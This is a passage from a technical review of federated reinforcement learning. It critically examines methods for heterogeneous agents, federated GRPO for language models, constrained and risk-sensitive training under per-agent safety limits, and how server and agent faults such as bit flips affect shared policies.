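where d is the distance between the new local policy and the shared one. They measure it as half the sum of the absolute differences in action probabilities, averaged over the states the agent visits. An agent can't compute h, which depends on the other agents' data. FedKL, their algorithm, therefore penalises the distance with an adjustable coefficient. After each local update, the agent doubles the coefficient if the policy has moved more than 10 per cent beyond a target distance, and halves it if the policy has moved clearly less. In practice the distance is based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of how far two probability distributions differ. FedProx also penalises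 distance from the shared model, but measures it between parameters, and a small change in parameters can make a large change in behaviour.

The penalty also permits larger local steps, because it limits the total distance the policy moves and the steps usually partly cancel. Without it, each of 50 local steps has to be small enough to keep the policy within a safe distance even if all 50 go in the same direction.

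Xie and Song prove that an idealised version improves the total return in every round. The proof assumes a tabular setting, exact coefficients and a server that averages the action probabilities directly. These assumptions rule out the pillar problem. Xie and Song note that neural networks would add an error at the averaging step.

In Xie and Song's first experiment, a simulated robot arm had to reach a target. They varied the arm's starting patch among 60 patches in one test and added different noise to the agents' actions in another. At the same learning rate, FedKL reached a stable performance, while federated averaging and FedProx tended to fluctuate or diverge. In the second experiment, seven learning cars shared a figure-of-eight road with seven simulated human drivers. FedKL took about 50 rounds to reach a total reward of 350, while federated averaging and FedProx took about 110. When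 Xie and Song gave the other two methods larger steps, those methods learned as fast as FedKL but diverged after reaching their best reward. These results are averages over three runs with carefully tuned settings. The cars also affected one another's traffic, so the second experiment is partly a multi-agent problem.

Later comparisons have been less favourable. He and Joshi found that FedKL stagnated at low returns in simulated reaching and walking tasks, and got worse after about 30 rounds when the agents had ten different manipulation tasks. The navigation study in *Beyond Easy Clients* found no benefit either, although it had to adapt the penalty to an algorithm whose policy outputs a single action instead of probabilities. Both studies were promoting other methods, but their results suggest that the combination of algorithm, task and tuning matters at least as much as the penalty.

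### Giving hard environments more weight

In the navigation study, eight simulated wheeled robots learned to cross a five-metre arena to a goal using laser distance readings. Four trained in an empty arena, two among 20 randomly placed pillars, and two among 25 pillars in a fixed grid. The robots in the empty arena had learned nearly all they could by about round 30 of 60, yet averaging all eight robots equally gave those four half the total weight, and weighting by return gave them more than half.

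*Beyond Easy Clients* proposes a rule called FedDIA. Each robot tests the shared policy in its own arena before local training and tests its new policy afterwards. The rise in return measures improvement, and a low return before training indicates a hard environment. The server scales both measures to run from 0 to 1 across the robots and computes

score = improvement × (1 + difficulty).

Each robot's weight is then proportional to e raised to its score. A robot that hasn't improved scores 0, however hard its arena is, but still gets some weight. If one robot scores 2 and the other seven score 0, the first gets 51 per cent of the weight and the others get 7 per cent each. The extra test before training takes about 15 per cent of each round's time.

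The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three runs. The mean covers the three training arenas and two arenas where no robot had trained. The warehouse is another layout, built from models of industrial equipment.

| Method | Empty | Grid | Mean of five | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average | 99.2 | 61.4 | 68.7 | 49.4 |
| Weighted by return | 99.9 | 35.9 | 57.9 | 36.1 |
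| FedProx | 99.6 | 56.6 | 67.6 | 50.5 |
| FedKL | 99.2 | 58.4 | 66.9 | 39.7 |
| FedDIA | 98.5 | 75.1 | 75.5 | 61.6 |
| One robot alone, random pillars | 95.6 | 61.1 | 68.8 | 38.3 |

Weighting by return did worse than ignoring performance, which confirms the worry that it favours easy districts. The last row is a reason for caution about federation in general, because one robot that trained alone among random pillars did as well in the five arenas as the equal average of eight robots. Federation helped that robot only in unfamiliar surroundings such as the warehouse.

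The evidence for the difficulty bonus is weaker than for the whole rule. In a smaller test with four robots, the rule reached a success rate of 36.4 per cent, against 29.6 with improvement alone and 30.6 with difficulty alone. But the standard deviations ran from 5 to 8 points, and making the bonus one quarter stronger lowered the success rate to 22.4 per cent. FedDIA kept its lead when only 8 of 40 robots took part in each round, at 42.0 per cent against 33.2 for the equal average. Its mean also stayed at 75.6 when one robot's actions were random, but this doesn't show that it would withstand a robot that misreported its improvement.

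FedDIA works here because one policy can suit every arena, since a robot's laser shows whether there are pillars ahead. The robots compete only for influence over training. At the bridge, the best actions conflict, so the rule would probably never settle. Suppose local training takes each drone all the way to its own best action, and the server averages the drones' values of p directly. Starting from p = 1, only the third drone can improve, and its high weight brings p down to 0.21. The other two then improve most and raise p to 0.84, the third brings it back to 0.21, and the cycle repeats.

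### A shared starting point

Personalisation gives up the single policy. Jin and colleagues, for instance, let each agent keep its own small set of numbers describing its environment and share the rest of the network. Beikmohammadi and colleagues have the agents learn a common starting point, from which each takes one gradient step in its own environment before deployment. The idea comes from meta-learning, which trains a model to adapt quickly. The objective is

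J₁(θ + α∇J₁(θ)) + … + Jₙ(θ + α∇Jₙ(θ)),

where α is the length of the adaptation step. With α = 0 it is the ordinary sum of returns. At the bridge, a good starting point would be undecided, so that one step could take each drone to its own best action and the total to 2.

Computing the exact gradient of this objective requires second derivatives, because changing θ also changes the direction of the adaptation step. Beikmohammadi and colleagues prove that the exact method approaches a stationary point, where the gradient is close to zero, though this point may not be the best one. They assume bounded rewards and smooth policies but set no limit on how much the environments differ. Halving the tolerated squared gradient takes about 2.8 times as many rounds. A version that drops the second derivatives requires less computation but stops short of a stationary point by an amount proportional to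 α.

They first tested the method on eight agents in a 5 × 5 grid that differed only in the goal cell. After one adaptation step, the exact method reached a value of 0.79, the version that needs less computation reached 0.73, and an ordinary shared policy that was also adapted reached 0.68. A random policy scored 0.24. The exact method's starting point scored only 0.51 before the step, so most of the benefit came from adapting at all. In a second test, with a small neural network, the exact method needed about 1,000 trajectories to estimate the second derivatives, compared with 10 for each of its other two estimates. Even then, it trained properly in only 6 of 10 runs.

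The version that needs fewer resources was trained on six goals. New agents that used its starting point reached three unseen goals in 75 per cent of attempts without adaptation, and in up to 86 per cent after one step estimated from 200 trajectories. With 100 trajectories, they succeeded in 80 per cent of attempts, compared with 18 per cent for an agent that learned from scratch. All the goals lay on one arc, so the agents had a common direction to learn.

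A new agent training alone needed about 2,000 trajectories to match the starting policy before adaptation. Training that starting policy had used 90,000 trajectories, so if only the savings for new agents count, about 45 of them must join to offset that number. The operator also has a separate policy to test for every agent.

### Sharing habits instead of policies

In FedGuide, He and Joshi keep every policy local and share a model of behaviour. Each agent first trains a diffusion model on recorded experience. The model generates an action by starting from random noise and removing it step by step until the result resembles the actions in the data. It represents what an agent tends to do in a state, whether or not that earned much reward, and can represent several distinct ways of acting in the same state.

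The agents send part of this model to the server, which maintains several such models, called experts. In each round the server matches agents to similar experts, allowing partial matches, and updates each expert from the agents matched to it. Every agent then receives its own mixture of experts and is penalized for straying from it while improving its policy. At the pillar, an equal mixture of a left-turning and a right-turning expert would propose left or right equally often, and almost never straight on. However, the server still updates each expert by averaging parameters, so the pillar problem can return if it matches dissimilar agents to the same expert. He and Joshi used eight experts for eight agents in most tests, so dissimilar agents had less need to share an expert than they would in a large fleet.

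In the toy problem with four peaks, FedGuide kept all four. He and Joshi then compared it with four other federated methods in simulated tasks, with five runs each. In a reaching task where the environments differed strongly, federated averaging and FedKL fell to returns of around −1,000, a federated actor-critic method stalled at −100, and FedGuide reached about 100. The actor-critic method did best in the harder version of a hopping task. With ten different manipulation tasks, FedGuide had the best final return, but no method improved much, because learning to push an object helps little with grasping one.

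He and Joshi compared FedGuide, which keeps each agent's policy local, with a variant that also averaged the policies at the server. In all nine settings, the variant's returns over the last 20 rounds fluctuated more relative to their mean (0.40 versus 0.16 on the hopping task). This is fairly direct evidence that policy averaging itself causes instability, though only in simulation. FedGuide assumes that the agents' behavior overlaps, and He and Joshi expect it to fail if tasks or rewards differ too much.

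### Language models trained on unlike data

The same difficulties appear when several organisations train one language model by reinforcement learning. The model is the policy, the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds a token (a word or piece of a word). Adding a token works the same way for every organisation, so their environments differ in the prompts, which are the starting states, and in how they reward answers. A prompt usually shows what the task is, such as algebra or programming, so one model can in principle serve everyone. A conflict arises only if two organisations would reward different answers to the same prompt.

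*FGRPO* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) federates group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which trains a language model without a critic. For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, and the advantage of an answer is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation. This division removes the scale of the rewards. Four answers with rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 1 have advantages of −1, −1, +1 and +1, and so do four answers with rewards of 0.90, 0.90, 0.92 and 0.92. An organisation whose model's answers earn nearly equal rewards can therefore send as large an update as one whose model has just begun to solve hard problems.

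FGRPO weights each organisation by its recent progress. The server scores each organisation by subtracting the running average of its reward from its latest reward, then dividing by the typical size of recent changes. Suppose one organisation's hard mathematics task rises from an average of 0.20 to 0.26, with typical changes of 0.03, and another's easy task rises from an average of 0.90 to 0.91, with typical changes of 0.01. Their scores are 2 and 1. The server makes each weight proportional to exp(score / temperature), and lowers the temperature during training. The mathematics task gets 73 per cent of the weight at a temperature of 1, and 88 per cent at 0.5.

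Chen and colleagues report that FGRPO consistently outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks, with various models, numbers of participants and degrees of heterogeneity. Their theorem gives less support to the weighting. It assumes smooth objectives, bounded gradients and a bound κ on how far the organisations' gradients differ from the average. The mean squared gradient then falls with training to a floor proportional to

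e^(2h/τ) · (κ² + σ²/E),

where h is here the largest possible score, τ the lowest temperature, σ² the noise in the gradients and E the number of local steps. More local steps reduce the contribution of noise, but nothing in training removes κ². With h = 1 and τ = 0.5, the exponential factor is about 55, whereas equal weights would make it 1. Stronger weighting thus raises the guaranteed error, and the case for it depends on the experiments.

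The robot study gives a reason for caution here. It tested FGRL, an earlier rule that weights each robot by its improvement on its own previous performance, and measured a mean success rate of 56.3 per cent, compared with 68.7 per cent for the equal average. *Beyond Easy Clients* attributes the lower rate to measuring each robot's improvement from a different starting point and to ignoring how hard its environment is. FGRPO reduces the first problem by dividing by typical changes, but its score still doesn't account for difficulty.

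## Keeping every agent within its safety limits

The delivery drones lose 100 points for each collision, but a penalty is an awkward way to set a limit on collisions. Suppose a low route earns 6 points more than a high one before penalties, and 30 per cent of low flights end in a collision, while no high flights do. The best policy always flies low if the penalty is below 20 points and always flies high if it is above 20. A designer who can accept collisions on 10 per cent of flights can't get that rate by adjusting the penalty, but can specify it directly as a limit in constrained reinforcement learning.

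### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds one or more cost functions to the usual model, each with its own limit. A cost function might assign 1 to a collision and 0 to everything else. The expected cost C(θ) is the expected total of these numbers over a flight, discounted in the same way as rewards. The task is then to

maximise J(θ) subject to Cᵢ(θ) ≤ dᵢ for every limit i,

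where J is the expected return. With a limit of 0.1 on collisions, and ignoring discounting, the best policy in the example flies low a third of the time.

A limit of this kind applies to an average over many flights, so it doesn't forbid any state. *Federated Reinforcement Learning with Constraint Heterogeneity* (Jin, Zhang and Zhang, 2024) uses a test called WindyCliff, in which a walker crosses a 4 × 10 grid with three hazard zones while wind sometimes pushes it towards the bottom. Entering a zone brings a penalty of 10, and the limit for each zone is 1.5. The walker could therefore enter each zone in 15 of every 100 episodes, and more often with discounting, because a late entry then counts for less than 10. The paper nevertheless describes these limits as prohibiting the walker from reaching the zones. Ruling out entry would require a limit of zero, which the wind may make impossible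 to meet.

An agent whose final policy is within its safety limit may still have caused many collisions during training. *Federated Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Distributional Critic Regularization* (Millard, Alm and colleagues, 2026) mentions constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that enforces expected-cost limits during training as well. None of the federated methods below guarantees that every policy the agents try during training stays within the limits.

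### Why a fleet average is not enough

Suppose three drones use the same policy and have collision rates of 0.02 in the suburbs, 0.03 in the business district and 0.25 at the harbour. The mean is 0.10, so the fleet meets a limit of 0.10 on its mean collision rate, even though the harbour drone's rate is two and a half times that limit. If the suburban drone then stops colliding, the harbour rate can rise to 0.27 without breaking the fleet's limit.

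Alternatively, each agent can have its own limit. Requiring every agent to stay within its limit is the same as requiring the largest excess, max(Cᵢ − dᵢ), to be zero or less. "Per-agent" and "worst-case" constraints therefore allow the same policies and differ only in how an algorithm searches for one. Both are harder to satisfy than a limit on the fleet average, and if the districts require opposite actions in the same state, no shared policy may satisfy them all.

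Luo, Upadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Softmax Weighted Switching Gradient Method for Distributed Stochastic Minimax Optimization*, show the difference on a simpler problem. They divided breast tumour data among 20 participants, who trained a classifier under a limit on its loss for the rarer class. An algorithm that constrained only the average loss met the limit on average, but the worst-off participant's loss kept exceeding it, even though all participants had data from the same distribution.

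### A price on each limit

Jin and colleagues study agents that have the same dynamics and rewards but can each observe only one of the costs. For example, one drone might carry a collision sensor, another a noise meter, and a third a battery-wear monitor. The shared policy has to satisfy all three limits, although no drone can check more than one. Jin and colleagues' own examples are language models that serve different groups of users, and medical treatment where recording every side effect for every patient would be too expensive.

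Their solution is a primal-dual method, which attaches an adjustable price λᵢ ≥ 0 to each limit. It works with the Lagrangian,

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) + Σᵢ λᵢ(dᵢ − Cᵢ(θ)).

The algorithm changes θ to raise L and changes the prices to lower it. When a cost is above its limit, the bracket is negative, so the algorithm raises the price to lower L. In the example with two routes, the price settles around 20, where both routes are worth the same. At a lower price, the policy moves towards the low route, collisions exceed the limit and the price goes up again.

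No drone can compute L, because it contains costs that only other drones observe. Jin and colleagues therefore split it into N local parts,

Lᵢ(θ, λᵢ) = J(θ)/N + λᵢ(dᵢ − Cᵢ(θ)),

which add up to L. Each part needs only the reward and one cost.

In each round, every agent estimates its own expected cost Cᵢ from its trajectories and takes a policy step using a combined advantage, which is the reward advantage divided by N, minus λᵢ times the cost advantage. It also updates its penalty weight λᵢ by adding a multiple of (Cᵢ − dᵢ), where dᵢ is its cost limit, and keeps the result between zero and a fixed ceiling. After E such steps, the server takes the unweighted mean of the agents' parameters. The cost records and the critic that estimates future costs stay with the agents.

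The algorithm also lets agents send their Lagrange multipliers (the weights on their safety constraints) in case the server's aggregation rule uses them, but a plain average doesn't need them. Keeping the multipliers local protects privacy better, since a rising multiplier shows that an agent is over its limit. *Distributed primal-dual algorithm for constrained multi-agent reinforcement learning under coupled policies* (2025) criticises an earlier method on privacy grounds because its agents needed access to everyone's multipliers.

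Suppose a short cut has a reward advantage of 6 and raises expected collisions by 0.2. It doesn't affect noise or battery wear, which are both within their limits and have a penalty weight of zero. The combined advantages for the three drones are then 2, 2 and 2 − 0.2λ, where λ is the penalty weight on collisions. Their sum is positive, and favours the short cut, until λ reaches 30. If the collision rate is 0.25, the limit is 0.10 and each step adds 20 times the excess to λ, then λ rises by 3 per step and takes ten steps to get from 0 to 30. The drones stay over the collision limit during those steps, and the excess collisions raise λ.

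If the ceiling on the Lagrange multipliers were below 30, the method could never enforce this limit. Jin and colleagues prove that the optimal multipliers add up to at most 1/((1 − γ)ξ) when rewards are scaled from 0 to 1. The proof assumes that at least one policy satisfies every limit by a margin of ξ. With γ = 0.9 and ξ = 0.05, the bound is 200, so a fleet that can meet its limits only by a small margin may need very large multipliers.

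The convergence guarantee covers FedNPG, the version of the method that uses natural policy gradients. After T steps, the expected loss of return and the expected excess cost are both at most of order

|A|·E·N / (√T·(1 − γ)³),

up to logarithmic factors, where |A| is the number of actions. There is also a remainder, due to imperfect function approximation and limited samples, which more steps don't remove. Twice as many agents need four times as many steps for the same bound, so there is no linear speed-up here. Each new agent brings a new limit, and Jin and colleagues point out that bounds for a single agent that observes all N costs also get worse as N grows.

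This guarantee applies to a policy that the algorithm picks at random from all those it produced. In the two-route example, a third of those policies could always fly low and the rest always fly high. A random pick then has an expected collision rate of 0.10, exactly at the limit. But the policy that the drones receive has a rate of either 0.30 or zero, so an operator would still have to test it.

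The experiments are small simulations. On random problems with three states and four limits, FedNPG did about as well as an agent that observed every cost. Jin and colleagues also tested a deep-network version, FedPPO, on three standard control tasks with two costs each. In their version of CartPole, for example, one agent incurs a cost for each step the cart spends in certain strips of track, and the other incurs a cost for each step in the strips next to them. A cart can easily avoid one set by standing in the other. Agents that trained alone kept to their own limit and broke the other, while FedPPO met both limits and still reached the maximum reward. The limits allowed a total cost of 20, at one unit per step, so the cart could still spend some time in the strips. Because all the agents had the same dynamics, these results don't show that the method would work for drones in different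 districts.

### Constraining the worst-off agent

Luo and colleagues avoid Lagrange multipliers because only some agents take part in each round of a large system, so the absent agents' multipliers go out of date. In their method, each participating agent tests the shared policy and sends the server its estimated return and its excess over its safety limit. The server then averages the excesses, weighting each in proportion to e raised to α times that excess.

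For the three drones with a limit of 0.10 each, the excesses are −0.08, −0.07 and 0.15. With α = 0, their average is 0 and the fleet appears to be within its limit. With α = 10, the harbour drone gets 83 per cent of the weight and the average is 0.11. If the average is above a small threshold, all participating agents use the round to reduce their costs, and the server gives the most weight to updates from the agents with the largest excesses. Otherwise, they all try to raise their returns, and the server gives the most weight to the agent with the lowest return.

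A large α tracks the worst-off agent closely but can make training unstable. In a toy problem where two agents pull one parameter in opposite directions, Luo and colleagues show that the parameter bounces back and forth forever if α times the step size is above 2. Noise in the cost estimates can also trigger the switch at the wrong time. *Variance Reduction for Stochastic Switching in Functionally Constrained Federated Optimization* (2026) found that standard ways of reducing noise did not steady the switch enough in a similar method. With partial participation, the worst-off agent also misses some rounds (half of them if half the agents take part), and the others may then raise their returns while it is over its limit.

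The theory guarantees that, with high probability, the result has close to the best possible worst-case performance and meets or nearly meets every limit. It assumes that each agent's loss and cost are convex functions of the parameters, which is generally false for neural networks.

The reinforcement learning test used CartPole with ten agents. Four had Earth's gravity, three had Mars's and three had Jupiter's, and their poles also differed. An agent received a penalty of 1 for every step in which the cart was in a forbidden strip or the pole leaned more than 6 degrees, and each agent had its own penalty limit between 25 and 35. Over five runs, the worst-case violation averaged 306.60, compared with 379.20 for a method that constrained the average. The worst-case return was 69.73, compared with 60.99, but this difference means little because the standard deviations were nearly 70.

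In the test by Luo and colleagues, the method gave a violation 19 per cent smaller than an average constraint did. They conclude that their method keeps the most vulnerable agents within their safety limits, but a violation of 306.60 doesn't support that, because an agent within its budget has a violation of zero. They don't explain the unit, and if the figure is a total over training, the final policy could still be within budget.

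### Weighting the worst outcomes

Even a limit on every agent's expected cost can hide rare disasters, because ten scraped rotors and one destroyed drone may add up to the same cost. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) measures how bad the worst outcomes are. At level α, it is the average of the worst fraction α of returns:

CVaR_α(X) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_u(X) du,

where VaR_u(X), the value at risk, is the return that the agent falls to or below with probability u. For example, suppose one policy returns 5 on every flight, and another returns 10 on nine flights out of ten and −40 on the tenth. Both have a mean of 5, but at α = 0.1 the CVaR is 5 for the steady policy and −40 for the other.

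Millard and colleagues use CVaR in a scheme where each agent keeps its own policy and shares only its critic. Each critic predicts a range of quantiles of the return instead of just its mean. When an agent improves its policy, it adds an advantage computed from the CVaR to the usual one. This makes actions that risk a very bad outcome less probable, even if they are good on average. The method discourages such outcomes but sets no limit on how often they may occur.

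The server still takes a plain mean of the critics' parameters, which can hide differences in risk between agents. If one drone's worst tenth of flights returns −40 and another's returns 5, a merged critic may predict about −17.5 for both, which understates the danger to the first drone. To counter this, each agent keeps its own recent critics and combines their predictions into a reference, giving more weight to the critics that predicted the lowest returns in the worst cases. It then limits how far the merged critic can move from that reference.

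The table gives means over 30 runs of two simulated tasks. In the first, six agents each ran a different warehouse with three robots, where entering a hazard cell occasionally caused a catastrophe. In the second, five agents drove on highways with different traffic.

| Method | Warehouse return | Catastrophes, % of episodes | Highway return | Accidents, % of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent alone | 483 | 3.2 | 23.2 | 81.1 |
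| Averaged critics | 555 | 2.4 | 27.8 | 73.6 |
| Averaged critics with CVaR | 545 | 2.0 | 30.2 | 67.8 |
| CVaR and local reference | 436 | 1.7 | 31.2 | 65.3 |

In the warehouses, the full method had 21 per cent less return than plain averaging of critics. Millard and colleagues explain that the hazard cells caused a catastrophe so rarely that crossing them usually increased return. On the highway, safety and return improved together, because a crash also reduces return. But even the safest method had an accident in about two thirds of highway episodes, so it reduced the risk but did not make the driving safe.

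### What a server can judge without trajectories

All these methods rely on the agents to measure safety. Haider and Mason (2026), in *Constraint-Aware Aggregation for Federated Reinforcement Learning in Microgrid Energy Coordination*, give the server side a larger role. They simulated five dairy farms that each control a battery and share a power line with a capacity of 12 units. The limit applies to the farms' total demand, so whether one farm's actions are safe depends on what the others do, which makes this partly a multi-agent problem.

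When the total exceeds 12, a coordinator divides the excess among the farms in proportion to the power each is drawing. The server scores each farm by its average reward minus its average share of the excess. It subtracts the lowest score from all five and weights the farms' parameters in proportion to the results. Scores of −20, −22, −25, −30 and −30 would give weights of 43, 35 and 22 per cent to the top three farms and almost nothing to the others.

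Over five runs, this rule lowered the mean violation from 9.77 with equal averaging to 0.90. With real demand data from a Finnish farm, the mean fell from 12.90 to 2.26. Haider and Mason report about 0.02 for a central controller that sees everything, but that figure can't be on the same scale, because the controller's average peak excess of at least 0.41 would alone make the mean at least 0.08 per farm. The peaks are a better comparison, at 0.79 for the federated rule and 0.41 to 0.46 for central control.

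The penalty for unsafe updates probably did not cause the improvement. Drawing one more unit of power lowers a farm's reward by 6 to 14 points, but when total demand is 14, that extra unit adds only about 0.14 to the farm's share of the excess. The weights are therefore close to what rewards alone would give. A rule that used only rewards had a mean violation of 4.04 (standard deviation 5.56), so the gap between the two rules could be largely chance. Haider and Mason claim statistical significance only for the comparison with equal averaging.

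Their server gives the least weight to farms with a large share of the excess, whereas the server of Luo and colleagues gives such agents the most. Giving them more weight makes sense if they have just computed how to lower their costs, whereas giving them less keeps a bad update out of the shared policy but discards what those farms learned about their own conditions. The coordinator also has to know how much power each farm draws at every step, which is much of what a farm might want to keep private.

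A server can't determine from parameters alone whether a policy is safe, because the same θ can have a collision rate of 0.02 in the suburbs and 0.25 at the harbour. Reports from the agents help, but reports on the local policies before averaging may not apply to the merged policy, as with the two drones that passed the pillar on opposite sides.

The server can leave the safety testing to the agents. It can send them the merged policy as a candidate, have each one test it against its own limit, and release it only if it passes every test. Otherwise the fleet keeps the old policy. Each agent needs to send back only a number or a yes or no, and its trajectories stay private. The robots in the FedDIA study ran this kind of test, though they measured return rather than safety. For a strict ban, such as a no-fly zone, each drone also needs its own check that can block an action before it happens.

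Such a test relies on accurate sensors and honest reporting by the agents. Flying an unsafe candidate is also dangerous, so each candidate should be tested in a simulator first. Rare collisions are hard to detect. A drone that collides on 2 per cent of flights has a 45 per cent chance of completing forty test flights safely. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand would take about 3,000 flights without a collision, in every district and for every new policy.

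## Faults in the server compared with faults in the agents

Every update and every new policy passes through the server, so it looks like a single point of failure, a component whose failure alone makes the whole system fail. The server can fail in four ways: it can stop, send out corrupted parameters, disclose the agents' data, or act dishonestly. An ordinary hardware fault can stop a server or corrupt its parameters. Disclosure and dishonesty depend mostly on who controls the server, so they need different protection.

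*PHOENIX* (2026), a paper on training language models, describes how hardware faults cause failures. Cosmic radiation, very small transistors or a low supply voltage can flip bits in a chip, from a single bit to hundreds of lines of memory cells. These faults are called transient because they corrupt data but leave the chip intact. If the error reaches the program, the output may still be correct, the program may crash or hang, or it may continue with wrong numbers. Engineers call the last outcome silent data corruption. Unlike a crash, it gives the operators of a drone fleet no warning.

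### When the server stops

Suppose the server for the five delivery drones loses power at noon. The drones deliver as well after noon as before, because each one chooses its actions using only its own sensors and its onboard copy of the network from the last broadcast. Those copies also preserve the shared policy, even if the outage destroys the server's disk.

An outage does stop the fleet's shared learning. With a round every two hours, the fleet misses twelve rounds in a one-day outage. If the drones save their trajectories in the meantime, each can compute its next gradient from 480 deliveries instead of forty. That gradient has about a twelfth of the usual variance, but the server can take only one step with it instead of twelve. If the drones keep learning on their own, their policies drift apart, as they would with a very long communication interval.

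An outage also prevents the operator from correcting a bad policy. If the last policy the server broadcast is dangerous in an east wind, all five drones keep flying with it until the server returns or they land. Some systems need a central machine for acting as well as learning. In Haider and Mason's simulation of dairy farms, a coordinator cut the farms' demand whenever they overloaded their shared power line. If the same machine also averaged the policies, its failure would immediately remove that protection.

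A server that has saved its state can recover quickly. Banerjee, Modi and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flotilla*, using ordinary federated learning with 46 Raspberry Pi computers that trained an image classifier. They killed the server program after every five rounds and restarted it, either on the same machine or on a standby. Starting the program took about 0.75 seconds, and loading the saved state less than 0.1 seconds. Completing the interrupted round then took about 171 seconds, compared with 178 for a normal round. Each crash therefore set training back by roughly one round, and accuracy followed much the same path as in a run without crashes.

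The software can save the state by writing a checkpoint, which is a copy of the state, to disk every k rounds, so a crash loses up to k rounds. It can also copy each change to a database on another machine as it happens. This added less than two seconds to a 47-minute run of 25 rounds, but a crash in the middle of a round can leave the state in the database half-updated. For the largest network, the checkpoint took up 560 megabytes, of which the shared model accounted for 43 and the agents' latest local models for most of the rest. A fleet that lost all of this could still restart from the drones' copies of θ, but without the records of which drones had taken part and how well they had done.

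The recovery times don't include the time it takes to notice a crash, because Banerjee and colleagues stopped the server themselves. They expect a separate service to detect crashes in practice. The standby server also needed the database and the message system through which agents and server find each other. If either fails, the standby can't take over, so the backup has moved the single point of failure to components that the operator hopes are more reliable.

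In *Training Through Failure* (2024), a study of parallel training, a server with checkpoints recovered promptly from one crash. After a second crash, however, it took about 10 per cent longer to reach 70 per cent accuracy than servers with stronger protection, such as chain replication, which keeps copies of the state on several machines. One of the other designs often had higher accuracy just after a recovery than before the crash, which suggests that gradients from an out-of-date model still help. This is mildly encouraging for drones that save their updates during an outage.

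*FailBench* (2026) compares eight ways to survive crashes in distributed training, four of them based on checkpoints. One of the four keeps the newest checkpoint in the memory of a neighbouring machine. Every broadcast in a federated fleet does something similar without extra work, because it leaves copies of the shared policy with the agents. Another of the four saves the state only after a shutdown warning, which avoids regular saving but does not protect against a sudden power cut.

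Agents stop too, but averaging the remaining ones usually still works. Banerjee and colleagues killed 89 of 208 agents during a run, and the final accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of a run with no failures. They attribute this to the data having the same distribution on every agent. If the harbour drone stops, though, the fleet loses its only source of experience from the harbour, and averaging the other four drones cannot replace it.

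### How averaging dilutes an error

Silent corruption is more dangerous than an outage because the drones keep flying with a corrupted policy. The extent of the error's spread depends on whether it starts in the server or in an agent.

Suppose 12 agents send their parameters and the server takes the plain mean. If a fault adds 6 to one weight in one agent's upload, the shared weight shifts by 6/12, or 0.5. If the same fault happens in the server after the averaging, the shared weight shifts by 6, and all 12 agents receive the full error.

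Averaging in later rounds does not remove this error. All 12 agents start from a weight that is 6 too high, and unless local learning changes it, they all send it back 6 too high, so the average is also 6 too high. If the fault had affected only the radio link from the server to one drone, only that drone's weight would have started 6 too high, and the next averaging would have reduced the error to 0.5.

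When agents send gradients, an error that arises during the broadcast lasts only one round, because the next broadcast starts from the server's correct copy of θ. The agents' gradients from that round are less useful, since they come from flights with the wrong policy. An error in the server's copy stays until learning removes it.

The aggregation rule also affects how much one agent's error is diluted. Wan and colleagues use the smoothing average, which gives each agent's own parameters extra weight early in training. Suppose there are 12 agents, each agent's own parameters have a weight of 0.6, and one agent sends a value that is 6 too high. The faulty agent gets back a value 3.6 too high, and each of the others gets one 0.22 too high. The errors still add up to 6, but take several rounds to spread evenly.

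Dilution reduces the effect of an agent's fault, but any of the 12 agents can have one. If every machine, including the server, has a 1 per cent chance of such an error in each round, and an error shifts the shared weight by 0.5 when it occurs in an agent and by 6 when it occurs in the server, the expected shift per round is 12 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.06 from the agents and 0.01 × 6 = 0.06 from the server. The agents' shifts are smaller but more frequent, occurring in about one round in nine, compared with one in a hundred for the server.

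The argument for protecting the server first therefore assumes that harm grows faster than the size of the error. That assumption is plausible for a neural network whose weights mostly lie between −1 and 1. A shift of 0.5 in one weight may change few actions, and further training can correct it, but a shift of 6 can outweigh all of the unit's other inputs.

### Bit flips in two simulations

FRL-FI, a study by Wan and colleagues, compared the two kinds of fault experimentally. In the first simulation, 12 agents each learned to cross a maze of 10 × 10 cells. An agent could see only the four cells next to it, so it had 81 possible observations. It received +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for hitting an obstacle, 0.1 for moving closer to the goal and −0.1 for moving away. The policy was a neural network with 8-bit weights. Wan and colleagues flipped up to about 2 per cent of the bits at different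 points during roughly 1,000 training episodes, ran each case 1,000 times, and measured how often the agents reached their goals.

In the second simulation, four drones flew through realistic three-dimensional scenes. Each drone had a front-facing camera and could choose from 25 actions. The drones had no destination and only had to avoid obstacles for as long as possible. They had already trained offline, and the faults occurred while they fine-tuned the policy in flight. Wan and colleagues repeated each case 100 times and measured the average distance flown before a collision.

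In the study, "server faults" include every error in the data that agents receive, whether it arose in the server's memory or on the link from the server. "Agent faults" likewise include errors on the link to the server. The study therefore compares errors in what agents receive with errors in what they send, and some of the harm attributed to the server could come from a bad radio connection. A checksum (a short number computed from the message) lets the receiver reject a message damaged on the way and ask for it again, but it can't help if the server computed the checksum from weights that were already wrong.

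The table gives results at the highest error rate tested, from Wan and colleagues' slides on the study. The last column is for a single agent that trained without a server and also had faults.

| Time of fault | Agent faults | Server faults | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, early | 99% | 99% | 98% |
| Maze, just past halfway | 97% | 94% | 83% |
| Maze, near the end | 92% | 57% | 40% |
| Drones, early | 697 m | 688 m | 670 m |
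| Drones, middle | 681 m | 656 m | 638 m |
| Drones, late | 649 m | 582 m | 571 m |

Server faults did more harm than agent faults, as expected from the dilution argument, and late faults did more harm than early ones. After an early fault, the agents had hundreds of episodes to relearn what they had lost. After a late one, they had little time left and also explored less. When Wan and colleagues injected faults at episode 900 and then trained for longer, the agents always returned to a success rate above 96 per cent. The extra training takes only computing time in a simulation, but real drones would have to relearn by flying, and some would crash.

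The harm also depended strongly on the error rate. At about half the highest rate, server faults near the end of training did no visible harm, and the maze agents had a success rate of 98 per cent. A few flipped bits sometimes raised the success rate slightly. Wan and colleagues compare this to the small amounts of noise that engineers add to make a network generalise better.

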